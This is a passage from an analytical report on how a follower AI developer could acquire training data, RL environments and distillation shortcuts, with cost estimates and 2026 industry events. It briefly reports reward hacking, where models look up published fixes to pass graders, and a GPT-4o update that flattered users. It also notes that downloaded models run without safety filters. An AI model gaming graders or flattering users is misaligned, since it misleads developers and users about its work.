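A developer with a complete training recipe still needs the data to carry it out. This data comes in four kinds: text that anyone can download, text that its owners license or keep private, work commissioned from human experts, and records of people using a product. Public text costs almost nothing, and experts' work is expensive but can be bought. User records are the hardest to buy because a company usually gets them only by having users.

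### Public text

Anyone can now download roughly as much text as a leading developer used in 2024. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, the archive the Olmo team started from, is free, and several groups give away cleaned versions of it. In 2024 Hugging Face released FineWeb, which has about 15 trillion tokens of English text from 96 snapshots of the archive. Nvidia's Nemotron-CC, released later that year, has 6.3 trillion tokens, including 1.9 trillion that a language model wrote by reworking web pages. It is smaller than FineWeb partly because Nvidia removed duplicates across the whole archive. In 2025 Hugging Face added FinePDFs, about 3 trillion tokens from PDF files, which most web collections leave out.

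It is harder to tell whether the free text is as good as private text. No developer has published a comparison of two otherwise identical models, one trained on open data and one on a frontier developer's private collection. In a fairly close test, Nvidia trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, just under half of them from Nemotron-CC, and compared it with Meta's Llama 3.1 model of the same size. Nvidia's model scored five points higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and about half a point higher on average across ten tests. The two models differed in more than their web text, so the result shows only that open web text was not obviously worse than Meta's.

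For the Common Pile, EleutherAI and its partners collected eight terabytes of text, using only text that is in the public domain or carries a licence allowing reuse. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on it, one on a trillion tokens and one on two trillion. These did about as well as models of the same size and length of training from the first two generations of Llama, which Meta had not limited to openly licensed text. Both were well behind Qwen3 8B, which Alibaba trained on 36 trillion tokens. A developer that avoids all copyright risk can therefore match models from 2023, but it may run out of text before it can match later ones.

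### Licensed and private text

Publishers, forums and ordinary companies hold a lot of text that is missing from these collections or that a cautious developer would not use without permission. Reuters put Google's licence for Reddit posts at about \$60 million a year. The Wall Street Journal valued News Corp's deal with OpenAI at more than \$250 million over five years, though part of that pays for showing news in ChatGPT's answers. HarperCollins agreed to license some of its non-fiction for three years at \$5,000 a book.

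The largest known copyright settlement set a similar price per book. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers \$1.5 billion for downloading their books from pirate libraries, or about \$3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. If a book has 130,000 tokens, they contain 65 billion tokens, about 1% of the mix used for Olmo 3. At the same price, a trillion tokens of books would cost \$23 billion.

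But the \$3,000 was compensation for piracy, and buying and scanning printed books is a cheaper legal route, at least in the United States. The judge in the case had ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train on books obtained this way, which it had also done, though other courts may disagree. Half a million second-hand books at \$20 each would cost \$10 million, plus the scanning. Copyright mostly restrains organisations that worry about being sued, and a group planning serious harm is unlikely to worry about that.

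Companies' private code is also valuable, because it records real faults and how engineers fixed them. Demand for it is very high. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) say they believe buyers have acquired defunct start-ups just for their code. Thousands of companies have code like this, so no single owner can shut a developer out by refusing to sell. Some other private datasets have no close substitute, and the ones that matter most for building dangerous systems are probably biological.

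### Synthetic text

A developer short of training text can have an existing model write more, for example by turning a messy web page into clear questions and answers or explaining a rare topic in twenty ways. This helps a new model learn more from the same source, but it cannot add a fact that neither the source nor the existing model contains. Where software can check the results, as in mathematics and programming, the examples that pass can be better than the existing model's usual work. Diagnoses and legal arguments cannot be checked as easily.

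Training on generated text can also go wrong. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that when they trained each generation of a small language model on the previous generation's output, the text got steadily worse. They called this model collapse. A very simple "model" that consists only of an average and a variance (a measure of spread) shows why it happens. Suppose each generation estimates both from $n$ numbers drawn from the generation before, taking the variance as the mean squared distance from the sample average. After $t$ generations the expected variance is

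$$V_t = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^t V_0$$

With 100 numbers per generation, about 37% of the original variance is left after 100 generations. Rare values eventually go missing from a sample, and later generations then have no data on them.

Developers can largely avoid model collapse by keeping the original data. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that errors stopped building up when each generation of models trained on the original data plus all the synthetic data so far. Collapse is therefore a reason to keep human text, but it doesn't set a fixed limit on how much synthetic text a developer can use.

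Cost is a more practical limit on synthetic data. Generating it for Olmo 3 took over three times as many GPU-hours as the final training runs, though on a different type of chip. Developers can therefore make up for part of a data shortage by spending more on compute, and this expense falls as compute gets cheaper. The best model for generating the data may also belong to a rival, in which case training on its output is a form of distillation.

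### Work commissioned from experts

Developers pay doctors, lawyers, programmers and other specialists to write tasks, reference answers and marking schemes for post-training. Most hire them through firms such as Mercor, Surge AI and Handshake, whose revenues give a rough idea of the cost.

Mercor's revenue is the best documented. The Information obtained one of the company's financial documents, and 茄子 (2026) relays the figures in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Mercor took in \$614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build AI models, and paid roughly two-thirds to its experts. NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth \$4.2 Billion Each* reports that in November its chief executive, Brendan Foody, claimed sales of \$250 million in the latest month, or \$3 billion a year at that rate. The annual figure extrapolates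 from one good month and, like the first-half figure, includes the experts' share. Only outside estimates exist for Surge, whose revenue Kourabi and Patel put at close to \$1 billion a year.

A follower would need much less than this. Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu* cites a Forbes report that the six largest Chinese laboratories together spend about \$500 million a year with American data firms. That averages \$83 million each, close to the \$78 million payroll estimated earlier for a follower's whole technical team. The \$500 million figure comes from unnamed people in the industry, and repetition by other outlets doesn't make it more certain.

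The same data should also get cheaper with time. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* points out that a set of examples loses value as models improve, because developers can eventually have a newer model write similar ones. Sellers therefore want as many buyers as possible while the data are still worth something. They also face many competitors, and Palazzolo, in *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion*, thinks these start-ups have no lasting defence against them.

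China is trying to build its own data suppliers. In *The race to create AI applications is creating demand for training data*, Feng and Cao (2025) describe visiting a data-processing office in Shenyang, one of seven Chinese cities that want to become centres for this work. Its staff were labelling street maps for self-driving cars, which takes much less expertise than writing legal or medical tasks. According to Osawa, in *Why China's Answer to Surge AI Got a \$1 Billion Valuation*, a Chinese competitor to Surge had reached that valuation by September 2026 on only \$30 million of orders. If Forbes's figure is right, Chinese laboratories were spending more than sixteen times the value of those orders with American firms.

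So a newcomer with money can buy experts' time, but it must also know what to ask for. Even well-written legal problems are wasted if they are too easy for the model or come with a bad marking scheme. Frontier developers have learned this by paying for data that didn't help, and their suppliers have seen this happen.

### What suppliers pass on

Data firms can spread one laboratory's practices to others through ordinary business. ChinaTalk reports that Chinese laboratories have bought the same products that OpenAI and Anthropic bought, because a purchase by a frontier developer is good evidence that the data work. An American laboratory can pay up to four or five times more for exclusive rights. Even then, the supplier knows which tasks were too easy and which marking schemes failed, and can avoid those mistakes for the next customer. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic has sometimes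 advised new suppliers on building practice tasks, advice they could presumably use for other customers.

Mercor advertises something similar. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), which announced the company's latest funding, says of its work for AI laboratories and for other businesses: "What we learn on one side makes us better on the other." The same staff and methods also serve rival laboratories, though Foody was not describing transfers between them.

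It is unclear how much this has helped followers. Kourabi and Patel think Surge's products played a huge part in improving two Chinese models from 2025, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6, but they offer no comparison with versions trained without those products. The laboratories seem to take the risk seriously. When Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, then one of the largest data suppliers, in June 2025, several of Meta's competitors mostly stopped using Scale. Kourabi and Patel say these competitors did not want Meta to see which data they wanted most.

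Proprietary data can also be stolen. In March 2026, hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free library that connects software to AI services. Mercor confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a \$10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). An extortion group called Lapsus\$ then claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records, and published samples that appeared to include internal messages. Mercor would not answer questions about these claims, and reports that the hackers had also taken clients' datasets remained unconfirmed.

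The hackers allegedly offered copies for \$1 million each. Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* reports that Mercor was then paying its contractors more than \$1.5 million a day. A buyer might therefore have obtained months of experts' work for less than Mercor paid its contractors in a day, or might have received mostly contractors' personal details. At least seven lawsuits concern those details, which included computer screenshots, according to a summary in the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026). Screenshots taken during work could also show what a laboratory was asking for.

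Meta paused its work with Mercor within days, reportedly because it feared for its own secrets, and had not resumed by July. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were still customers that month (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a \$20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). There is no public evidence that anyone trained a model on the stolen data, but the breach shows that a thief who gets into one supplier might learn about several laboratories at once, even if each guards its own systems well. LiteLLM was compromised again in October 2026, when another attacker put malicious code into it and users downloaded that version about 49,000 times (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*).

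### Whether users give incumbents an advantage

Each time a programmer accepts, edits or deletes a suggestion from an AI model, the company that runs the product learns something about what the model got wrong. This feedback comes from real work and costs the company nothing extra. An outsider usually can't buy the records, because they contain customers' private material and the company doesn't want to help a competitor.

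The code editor Cursor provides the best public evidence that such records help. In September 2025 the company described retraining the model that suggests a programmer's next edit on users' reactions to more than 400 million requests a day. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often. Kourabi and Patel also credit user data with letting Cursor and its rival Windsurf train competitive models without a large laboratory's resources. They expect Google to have an even bigger advantage because it can see how hundreds of millions of people use its documents and spreadsheets. But by January 2026, internal politics seemed to have kept Google from using much of this data for training.

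OpenAI's spending suggests that users' conversations with a chatbot don't supply all the data a developer needs. OpenAI has the most chatbot users, yet Kourabi and Patel believe it spends more on buying data than Anthropic and many other labs. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 before its chatbot had a large audience.

Users' reactions can also teach a model the wrong thing. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter people. The company later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the flattery.

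A newcomer can also find partial substitutes for user records. The Allen Institute for AI offered free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to publish the conversations, and released a million of them as WildChat. A company could do the same with an open-weight model, or pay people to use its product for their normal work. Neither would match Cursor's 400 million requests a day, but Cursor needed that volume to refine one feature. User records probably matter more for making a product pleasant and reliable than for reaching a fixed level of capability. Long office or engineering projects may be an exception, since people rarely publish a record of every step.

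A well-funded organisation building a general system would probably lose a few months to its lack of proprietary data, mostly while it learned which expert work to commission. It could learn much of this while recruiting its team. A group that has to stay hidden could use the same public text, but would struggle to commission hundreds of experts without anyone asking what the work was for.

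## Reinforcement-learning environments

Much of the text for pre-training is free, but Kourabi and Patel note that nothing comparable exists for reinforcement learning (RL), so developers have to build most of the tasks from scratch or pay someone else to build them.

### Inside an environment

A typical coding environment starts from a real software project as it stood just before an engineer fixed a bug, such as a calendar program showing events on 29 February on the wrong day. The model gets a description of the bug, a copy of the code and a set of automated tests, at least one of which fails. It can read files, edit them and run commands inside a container, a sealed-off working space that the developer can copy and reset. When the model finishes, the grader runs the tests. The attempt scores 1 if the failing tests now pass and no other test has broken, and 0 otherwise.

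In early 2026, Barber and Denain reported for Epoch AI on what 18 people at environment suppliers and AI developers had told them. Their examples of environments include a copy of Airbnb, in which the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates, and a copy of Excel, in which it has to build a table from raw data. One copied application can support hundreds of tasks, but a coding environment often holds only one because it is easy to set up another snapshot of a project.

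Vague office requests take more work to turn into environments. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (黄 and 王, 2026) gives the example of a boss who writes only that he would like to see someone in Shanghai next week. The supplier has to build a mailbox, a calendar and a booking system that respond to whatever the model does and return to their starting state for the next attempt. Experts then break down what counts as a well-arranged meeting into separate conditions for the grader, sometimes more than a hundred. Many suppliers still deliver a recording of one correct route, which is little help if the model tries another.

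### What makes a task useful

A grader is only useful if the model can't get a high score without doing the work. In the calendar example, the model might find the published fix on the web, or open a later version of the project that already includes it. Training would then reward it for looking up answers. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named this kind of reward hacking as their main worry about quality, and one founder said it takes "many many iterations" to check for it.

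Graders can also reject good work. 黄 and 王 report that OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of human-checked bug-fixing tasks, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. OpenAI had picked problems that models often failed, so the share in the whole set is probably lower.

As with Olmo 3 and R1, the task must also be hard enough that some attempts fail and easy enough that some succeed. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

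$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model with a 2% pass rate on a task has a 28% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts and a 73% chance in 64. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Once a model passes a task about 70% of the time, a developer might drop the task and move on to harder ones.

A task is therefore useful only to models within a certain range of ability, and frontier models keep moving past that range. Jerry Wu, who runs Halluminate, a supplier of financial environments, estimates that the environments' complexity has to double every six to eight months to keep pushing frontier models (Shao (2026), in *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises \$30 Million*). A follower aiming at a fixed level of ability doesn't have this problem, because tasks that were the right difficulty for the first model to reach that level should be about right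 for the next one too.

### What 10,000 tasks cost

Most tasks cost between \$200 and \$2,000, according to Barber and Denain's interviewees, though a few complex software tasks cost \$20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about \$20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about \$300,000 for a good copy of a product as complex as Slack. Two founders separately said that exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five. Nobody publishes a price list, so these figures are recollections from a small group, some of whom sell environments.

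A developer might want 10,000 tasks for one field of work. A model-training team told 黄 and 王 that 10,000 to 100,000 good enough examples can make a model quite strong in some specialised fields. At the usual prices, 10,000 tasks would cost \$2 million to \$20 million.

The developer then has to pay for the compute to train on them. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, assume that each attempt produces 500,000 tokens, that a token costs what xAI charged customers for its Grok 4 model (\$15 per million), that the model makes 64 attempts, and that the developer uses each task in five training runs. The compute for one task is then

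$$\frac{500{,}000 \times 15}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 64 \times 5 = 2{,}400$$

dollars, or \$24 million for 10,000 tasks.

This estimate is probably too high for a follower. Erdil and colleagues take the figure of 64 attempts from DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek's own paper gives 16 per question for R1-Zero. Their figure of 500,000 tokens per attempt was a forecast, and attempts at frontier tasks averaged about 100,000 tokens when they wrote. They use the retail price of tokens because a developer could have sold the same computing time to customers, but a follower with no customers loses no sales. Their company, Mechanize, also builds environments, so it benefits if developers decide that expensive tasks are worth buying.

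| | Per task | 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Buying, low end | \$200 | \$2 million |
| Buying, high end | \$2,000 | \$20 million |
| Training compute, 64 attempts | \$2,400 | \$24 million |
| Training compute, 16 attempts | \$600 | \$6 million |

Even with the higher compute figure, the total is \$26 million to \$44 million, well below the \$78 million a year estimated earlier for a follower's technical staff. Copied applications might add to this if the task prices don't already include them. With 200 tasks per application, 10,000 tasks need 50 applications, which would cost \$1 million for simple websites or \$15 million for complex products. An organisation that can pay for a large training run can therefore pay for the environments in one field.

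A general system needs environments in many fields, and the leading developers spend far more on these. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over \$1 billion on environments in the following year. But Kourabi and Patel say that Anthropic often pays for exclusive contracts, and it needs new tasks that no existing model has mastered. A follower can spend less by buying older tasks that several customers have already paid for.

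### Prices and spending in late 2026

Recent prices in China are similar. 黄 and 王 reported in November 2026 that a record of a user's actions can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about \$150 to \$440), and a record of a complete office task for about 10,000 yuan (\$1,500). These records are raw material for building an environment, not finished environments.

Spending has risen quickly. Fleet, which sells copies of applications such as Salesforce and Excel, saw its annualised revenue rise from \$1 million in late 2025 to more than \$60 million within months, a person with knowledge of its fundraising told The Information. Halluminate has nine employees, but Wu says its annualised revenue is in the middle eight figures and that four of the top five closed American laboratories are paying customers. Scale AI wrote in February that nearly half of its new data projects involved RL environments.

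New suppliers keep appearing. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 in January 2026, most with fewer than 20 employees. Bespoke Labs raised \$40 million in July (Dina (2026), in *Bespoke Labs raises \$40M to train reliable AI agents*), and Plato raised \$16 million in October to build simulated workplaces (Stanciuc (2026), in *Plato raises \$16M to build fake offices*). If nine people can supply most of the leading laboratories in one field, a determined government or company could probably assemble a similar team. The team would still need practising specialists to write and review the tasks, as Halluminate does.

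Suppliers also have good reason to sell to followers. ChinaTalk found at least nine American firms selling data or environments to Chinese laboratories. One of them, AfterQuery, reportedly gets half of its \$100 million in annual revenue from China. Selling a finished environment to another customer costs almost nothing, and few rules restrict what a supplier may sell, even in fields such as hacking and biology.

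### Quality control

Barber and Denain's interviewees thought the hardest part was making many more tasks without lowering their quality. One founder said that finding experts is fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work is hard. A researcher worried that contractors who are supposed to write original tasks might have a language model write them instead. Another complained that many copies of websites are too buggy to be useful.

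Inexperienced buyers can't easily tell good tasks from bad. 黄 and 王 describe Chinese developers who test a supplier's data by training with and without it, and who blacklist suppliers whose data are a mess. That test requires a working RL system, which a newcomer may not have. One founder said that developers behind the frontier tend to use environments to produce worked examples for fine-tuning, because large-scale RL is hard to set up. Large-scale RL may involve running thousands of environments at once, and Kourabi and Patel report that Moonshot's system can run more than 10,000.

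Bad tasks waste compute as well as the purchase price. If a task costs $b$ to buy and $c$ to train on, and a share $u$ of tasks are usable, each usable task costs

$$\frac{b+c}{u}$$

Suppose that half of the \$200 tasks are usable and 90% of the \$2,000 ones. With \$2,400 of compute per task, a usable task costs \$5,200 from the cheap supplier and about \$4,900 from the expensive one, so the expensive tasks are the better buy, which is essentially the argument Erdil and colleagues make. But if compute gets ten times cheaper, the figures fall to \$880 and about \$2,500, which favors the cheap supplier. Their argument is therefore strongest for frontier developers, whose attempts keep getting longer and more expensive. A follower that waits for cheaper compute can waste more of it on bad tasks, though it still has to find those with gameable graders, because training on them can make the model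 worse.

### Free and automatically generated environments

A follower can also get many tasks for free. Prime Intellect, a company that rents out computing power, runs an open collection of environments aimed at smaller developers. According to Dataconomy, the company calls it a "Hugging Face for RL environments". The collection includes tasks based on well-known benchmarks, textbook questions and small AI research projects. Some developers also release the tasks they trained on, as the Allen Institute did with Olmo 3 and ByteDance's team did with its mathematics questions.

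Coding tasks are especially easy to collect, because public software projects record both bugs and fixes. SWE-rebench, an open set of such tasks, started with 450,000 proposed changes to GitHub projects. A language model worked out how to install each project, and software checked that the known fix repaired a failing test without breaking others. The 21,336 tasks that remained, less than 5% of the original number, would cost \$4 million to \$43 million at the usual prices. SWE-smith, a related method, gets more tasks from each project by adding new bugs to working code.

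*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how DeepSeek gathered RL tasks for agents on a larger scale:

| Type of task | Number | Environment | Source of the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | Real | Generated |
| Repairing software | 24,667 | Real | Extracted |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | Real | Extracted |
| General tasks | 4,417 | Generated | Generated |

For the general tasks, an AI agent built 1,827 environments. Given a category such as travel planning, it collected data from the internet into a database and wrote tools for using the data. It then wrote an easy task, a program that solved the task using only those tools, and another program that checked the solution. If the solution failed the check, the agent revised the programs until it passed. The agent then made the task harder step by step, adding tools where necessary. DeepSeek kept only tasks that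 its model solved at least once in 100 attempts.

One of the tasks is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel or restaurant, with spending limits that depend on the price of the second night's hotel. Checking whether a plan meets every condition is much easier than finding one that does, so a model can write tasks that it can't reliably solve. On a sample of 50, the DeepSeek model that had generated the tasks solved 12% at the first attempt, and GPT-5, the best closed model tested, solved 62%.

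DeepSeek then used RL to train an early version of V3.2 on the generated general tasks alone. The model's scores rose substantially on three tests of using software tools that weren't in the training. RL on search and coding tasks alone didn't improve those scores. The model had therefore learned something from the generated tasks that carried over to unfamiliar software.

### Whether generated tasks match commissioned ones

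Nobody seems to have published a direct test that trains two copies of one model with equal compute, one on generated tasks and the other on commissioned tasks. The indirect evidence is strongest for research agents, which search for information and write reports. Alibaba's *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes generating all the training data automatically, without human annotation. *QUEST* (2026) reports that an agent trained entirely on synthetic tasks approached or beat closed agents across eight benchmarks. The QUEST team, at Ohio State University, published its recipe, and Alibaba released its model and methods.

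Newer systems automate more of the work. According to a survey, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), one system creates coding tasks by having one agent build the environment, a second write the tests and a third describe the problem. In another, an agent breaks working systems to create repair tasks. *SPADE* (2026) goes further and trains the environment generator as well.

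Generated environments are often too simple or too tidy. *Agent-World* (2026) found that a single automated web search usually produced a small database with a simple structure. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) points out that real software has imperfections that generated environments tend to leave out. Checking generated environments is also difficult to automate across fields, because each method relies on checks specific to its own field, such as tests for code. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) finds no common standard for deciding whether a generated environment is correct.

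Commissioned tasks can capture more of the messiness of real work. Halluminate's August 2026 benchmark has 88 tasks based on real private-equity deals. In one, the agent had to revise a contract using 160 files and 21 emails while the terms of the deal kept changing. The best of seven frontier models averaged 51%. Models often lost points because they left out required changes or used outdated information.

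Developers' purchases give mixed evidence on whether they need tasks from outside suppliers. The leading American laboratories have the best models for generating tasks but still pay for commissioned ones. A supplier told 黄 and 王 that DeepSeek now has staff whose job is to buy data, but that Moonshot rarely buys from outside. The claim about Moonshot is hard to reconcile with Kourabi and Patel's view that Surge's environments greatly improved Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. If the supplier is right, a developer can build a strong agent mostly with its own tasks.

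Generated tasks are probably close in quality to commissioned ones when a program can check the result, as in much of coding and perhaps hacking, but probably worse when grading requires an expert's judgement. Some tasks can't run entirely in software. Kourabi and Patel note that a single biological experiment can take hours and cost hundreds or thousands of dollars, while a model can attempt a coding task 64 times for very little money.

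黄 and 王 estimate that China's market for this kind of data is six months to a year behind America's. A lack of environments would probably delay a well-funded follower with a working RL system by no more than that, and the follower could do much of the work of obtaining them while it built its team. A group that has to stay hidden would struggle to commission tasks, but it could download thousands of coding environments and generate more with an open-weight model without telling anyone what they were for.

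## Starting from someone else's model

A follower that lacks a good recipe, expert data or environments can still benefit from a developer that had them, because the finished model reflects all of that work. If the developer released the model's weights, the follower can download them and train the model further. If the developer only sells access, the follower can collect the model's answers and train another model on them. This is called distillation. Many followers do both.

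### Training an open-weight model further

Which steps the follower can skip depends on what the developer released. With a base model, it can skip pre-training, so it doesn't need the compute, the text or someone who can lead a large pre-training run. It still needs a working post-training recipe.

A finished reasoning model or agent saves much more. Anyone who downloaded R1 in January 2025 got the results of DeepSeek's reinforcement learning (RL) without running any. They only had to add the abilities they wanted that R1 lacked. If a released model can already do something dangerous, the follower only needs enough chips to run it.

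Where there is a gap, further training may not close it, because some models are too weak to benefit. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek first tried RL on a model with 7 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME, a mathematics competition, and their answers got longer but more repetitive. The same approach worked on models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters.

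DeepSeek also ran about 10,000 steps of RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small Alibaba model specialised in mathematics. It reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own post-trained version. A small model can therefore improve a lot through RL if its earlier training covered the right subject, so a follower with a narrow aim might manage with a weaker starting model than a follower who wants a general system.

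A downloaded model also comes without some of its developer's safeguards. DeepSeek's service has a separate filter that checks risky conversations and can retract an answer. In the company's tests on 1,120 questions, R1 gave unsafe answers 8.5% of the time with the filter and 25.2% without it. Someone running R1 on their own chips can leave the filter out.

Once somebody has released a strong enough model, followers can keep building on it, because the developer cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded.

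### How distillation works

A follower that wants to distil a model, called the teacher, into its own model, called the student, usually goes through four steps:

1. Collect questions, preferably ones with answers that software can check.
2. Have the teacher answer each question, often several times, and write out its reasoning.
3. Throw away answers that are wrong or hard to read.
4. Fine-tune the student to predict the remaining answers token by token.

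In its original sense, distillation used more information than this. At each point in the text, the teacher gives every possible next token $v$ a probability $q(v)$, and the student gives it a probability $p(v)$. The original method trains the student to minimise

$$L = -\sum_v q(v)\log p(v)$$

Suppose the teacher gives "therefore" a probability of 0.7, "so" 0.2 and "hence" 0.1. A student trained on these probabilities learns about all three words at once. If it is trained only on the finished text, it might get just "therefore", with a penalty of $-\log p(\text{therefore})$. Over many answers, the teacher would also write "so" and "hence" in proportion to their probabilities, and the average penalty would equal $L$. This means text alone can teach the student the same thing, but it takes more examples.

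An outsider who pays for access to a closed model usually gets only text, not the model's full probabilities. DeepSeek's paper describes its distillation experiment as ordinary fine-tuning on written samples, although Epoch AI describes it as using the teacher model's full probabilities. The experiment's results are therefore a fair guide to what an outsider could do with a teacher that shows its reasoning.

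### How much a student learns from R1

DeepSeek fine-tuned several open-weight Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 examples from R1, with no RL afterwards. The scores of the Qwen students fell as the models got smaller:

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 671 billion, 37 billion active | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
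| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |

MATH is a set of easier competition problems, and even the smallest student did well on it. The losses were much larger on AIME, the science questions in GPQA and the programming problems in LiveCodeBench. The smallest student scored higher than GPT-4o on AIME (28.9% to 9.3%) but lower on GPQA (33.8% to 49.9%) and LiveCodeBench (16.9% to 32.9%). Anyone who looked only at the mathematics scores would have greatly overestimated what it had learned.

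The results also depend on the choice of student. A Llama student with 70 billion parameters scored 70.0% on AIME, slightly below the Qwen student with 32 billion, though it did better on GPQA.

Distillation also beat RL on the same base model. After more than 10,000 steps of DeepSeek's RL, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 47.0% on AIME, about 26 points below the distilled version, and it scored lower on the other three tests. A follower without a good RL recipe would do better to copy one of these models than to try to repeat how DeepSeek made it. DeepSeek expected RL after distillation to raise the students' scores substantially. Olmo 3.1 Think, which slightly outscored R1 on AIME, used both distillation and RL.

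### How much compute distillation saves

Distillation takes very little compute. Epoch AI puts the 800,000 examples at about 4 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of the larger Olmo 3's pre-training tokens. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, one pass through them takes about $8 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP for a 32-billion-parameter student, roughly a five-thousandth of Epoch AI's compute estimate for R1.

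But this leaves out the compute used to make the student. Alibaba says it pre-trained the Qwen2.5 models on 18 trillion tokens, which comes to about $3.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for the 32-billion-parameter version, nearly as much as R1 took. DeepSeek's experiment needed so little compute because it used both shortcuts.

Epoch AI tried to estimate how much compute distillation saves when pre-training is included. For the Qwen students, it found that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed to reach a given GPQA score several-fold, and a given MATH score by a factor of hundreds or more. This gap suggests that single benchmarks are a poor guide. Two broader comparisons gave more modest figures. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth as many training tokens, though other parts of its recipe must have contributed. People preferred GPT-5's answers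 to GPT-5 mini's only about 56% of the time, though GPT-5 mini probably has far fewer parameters.

Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation might reduce the compute a developer needs several-fold across a broad range of abilities. One of these comparisons is of tokens and the other of parameters, and it is unclear how either converts into total compute.

If the saving is a factor of $s$ and the compute needed for a fixed level falls by a factor of $g$ each year, distillation lets a follower reach that level earlier by

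$$\frac{\ln s}{\ln g}$$

years. A fivefold saving is worth about eight months if requirements fall tenfold a year and about a year and a half if they fall threefold. A forecast should not simply add this to the general trend, though, because some of the measured fall in compute requirements probably came from distillation in the first place.

Epoch AI describes several limits to distillation. It would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. Distilled models may also do well on popular benchmarks but worse elsewhere, and OpenAI's mini models are often worse at recalling facts. The company that owns the teacher can keep its best model private or sell it only to selected customers. A follower that wants strong reasoning across many kinds of task will probably still need large-scale RL of its own, because a model learns some things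 only from its own trial and error.

The two shortcuts leave different things for the follower to do:

| Barrier | Training an open-weight model further | Distilling a stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | No pre-training, but experiments in post-training remain | Perhaps several-fold less, plus the cost of the teacher's answers |
| People and know-how | No pre-training leader needed, but post-training engineers are | Still needs engineers, and either a pre-training team or an open base model |
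| Recipe | Inherits the results of whatever training the developer finished | Copies the results of the teacher's recipe, but not how to run RL |
| Data | No pre-training text needed, but new skills need examples | Replaces many of the examples that experts would write |
| Environments | Needed for skills the model lacks | The teacher can write and grade tasks, but the follower has to run them |

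### The accusations of 2026

American companies and agencies have accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on a very large scale without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House committee that month, according to Just Security.

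Assuming 10,000 tokens per exchange, Epoch AI estimated that MiniMax might have collected 100 billion tokens, about 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models. On the same assumption, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to only 1.5 billion tokens. That could help with a particular skill, but it is less than half of what DeepSeek used to distil R1.

The numbers then grew. In June, Anthropic told two senators that operators linked to Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, as eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven Chinese laboratories and gave figures for five of them:

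| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The total is about 190 million, but it combines counts from periods of different lengths. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, yet its daily rate was more than three times as high. The June figure for Alibaba overlaps with the September one, so adding them would double-count the overlap.

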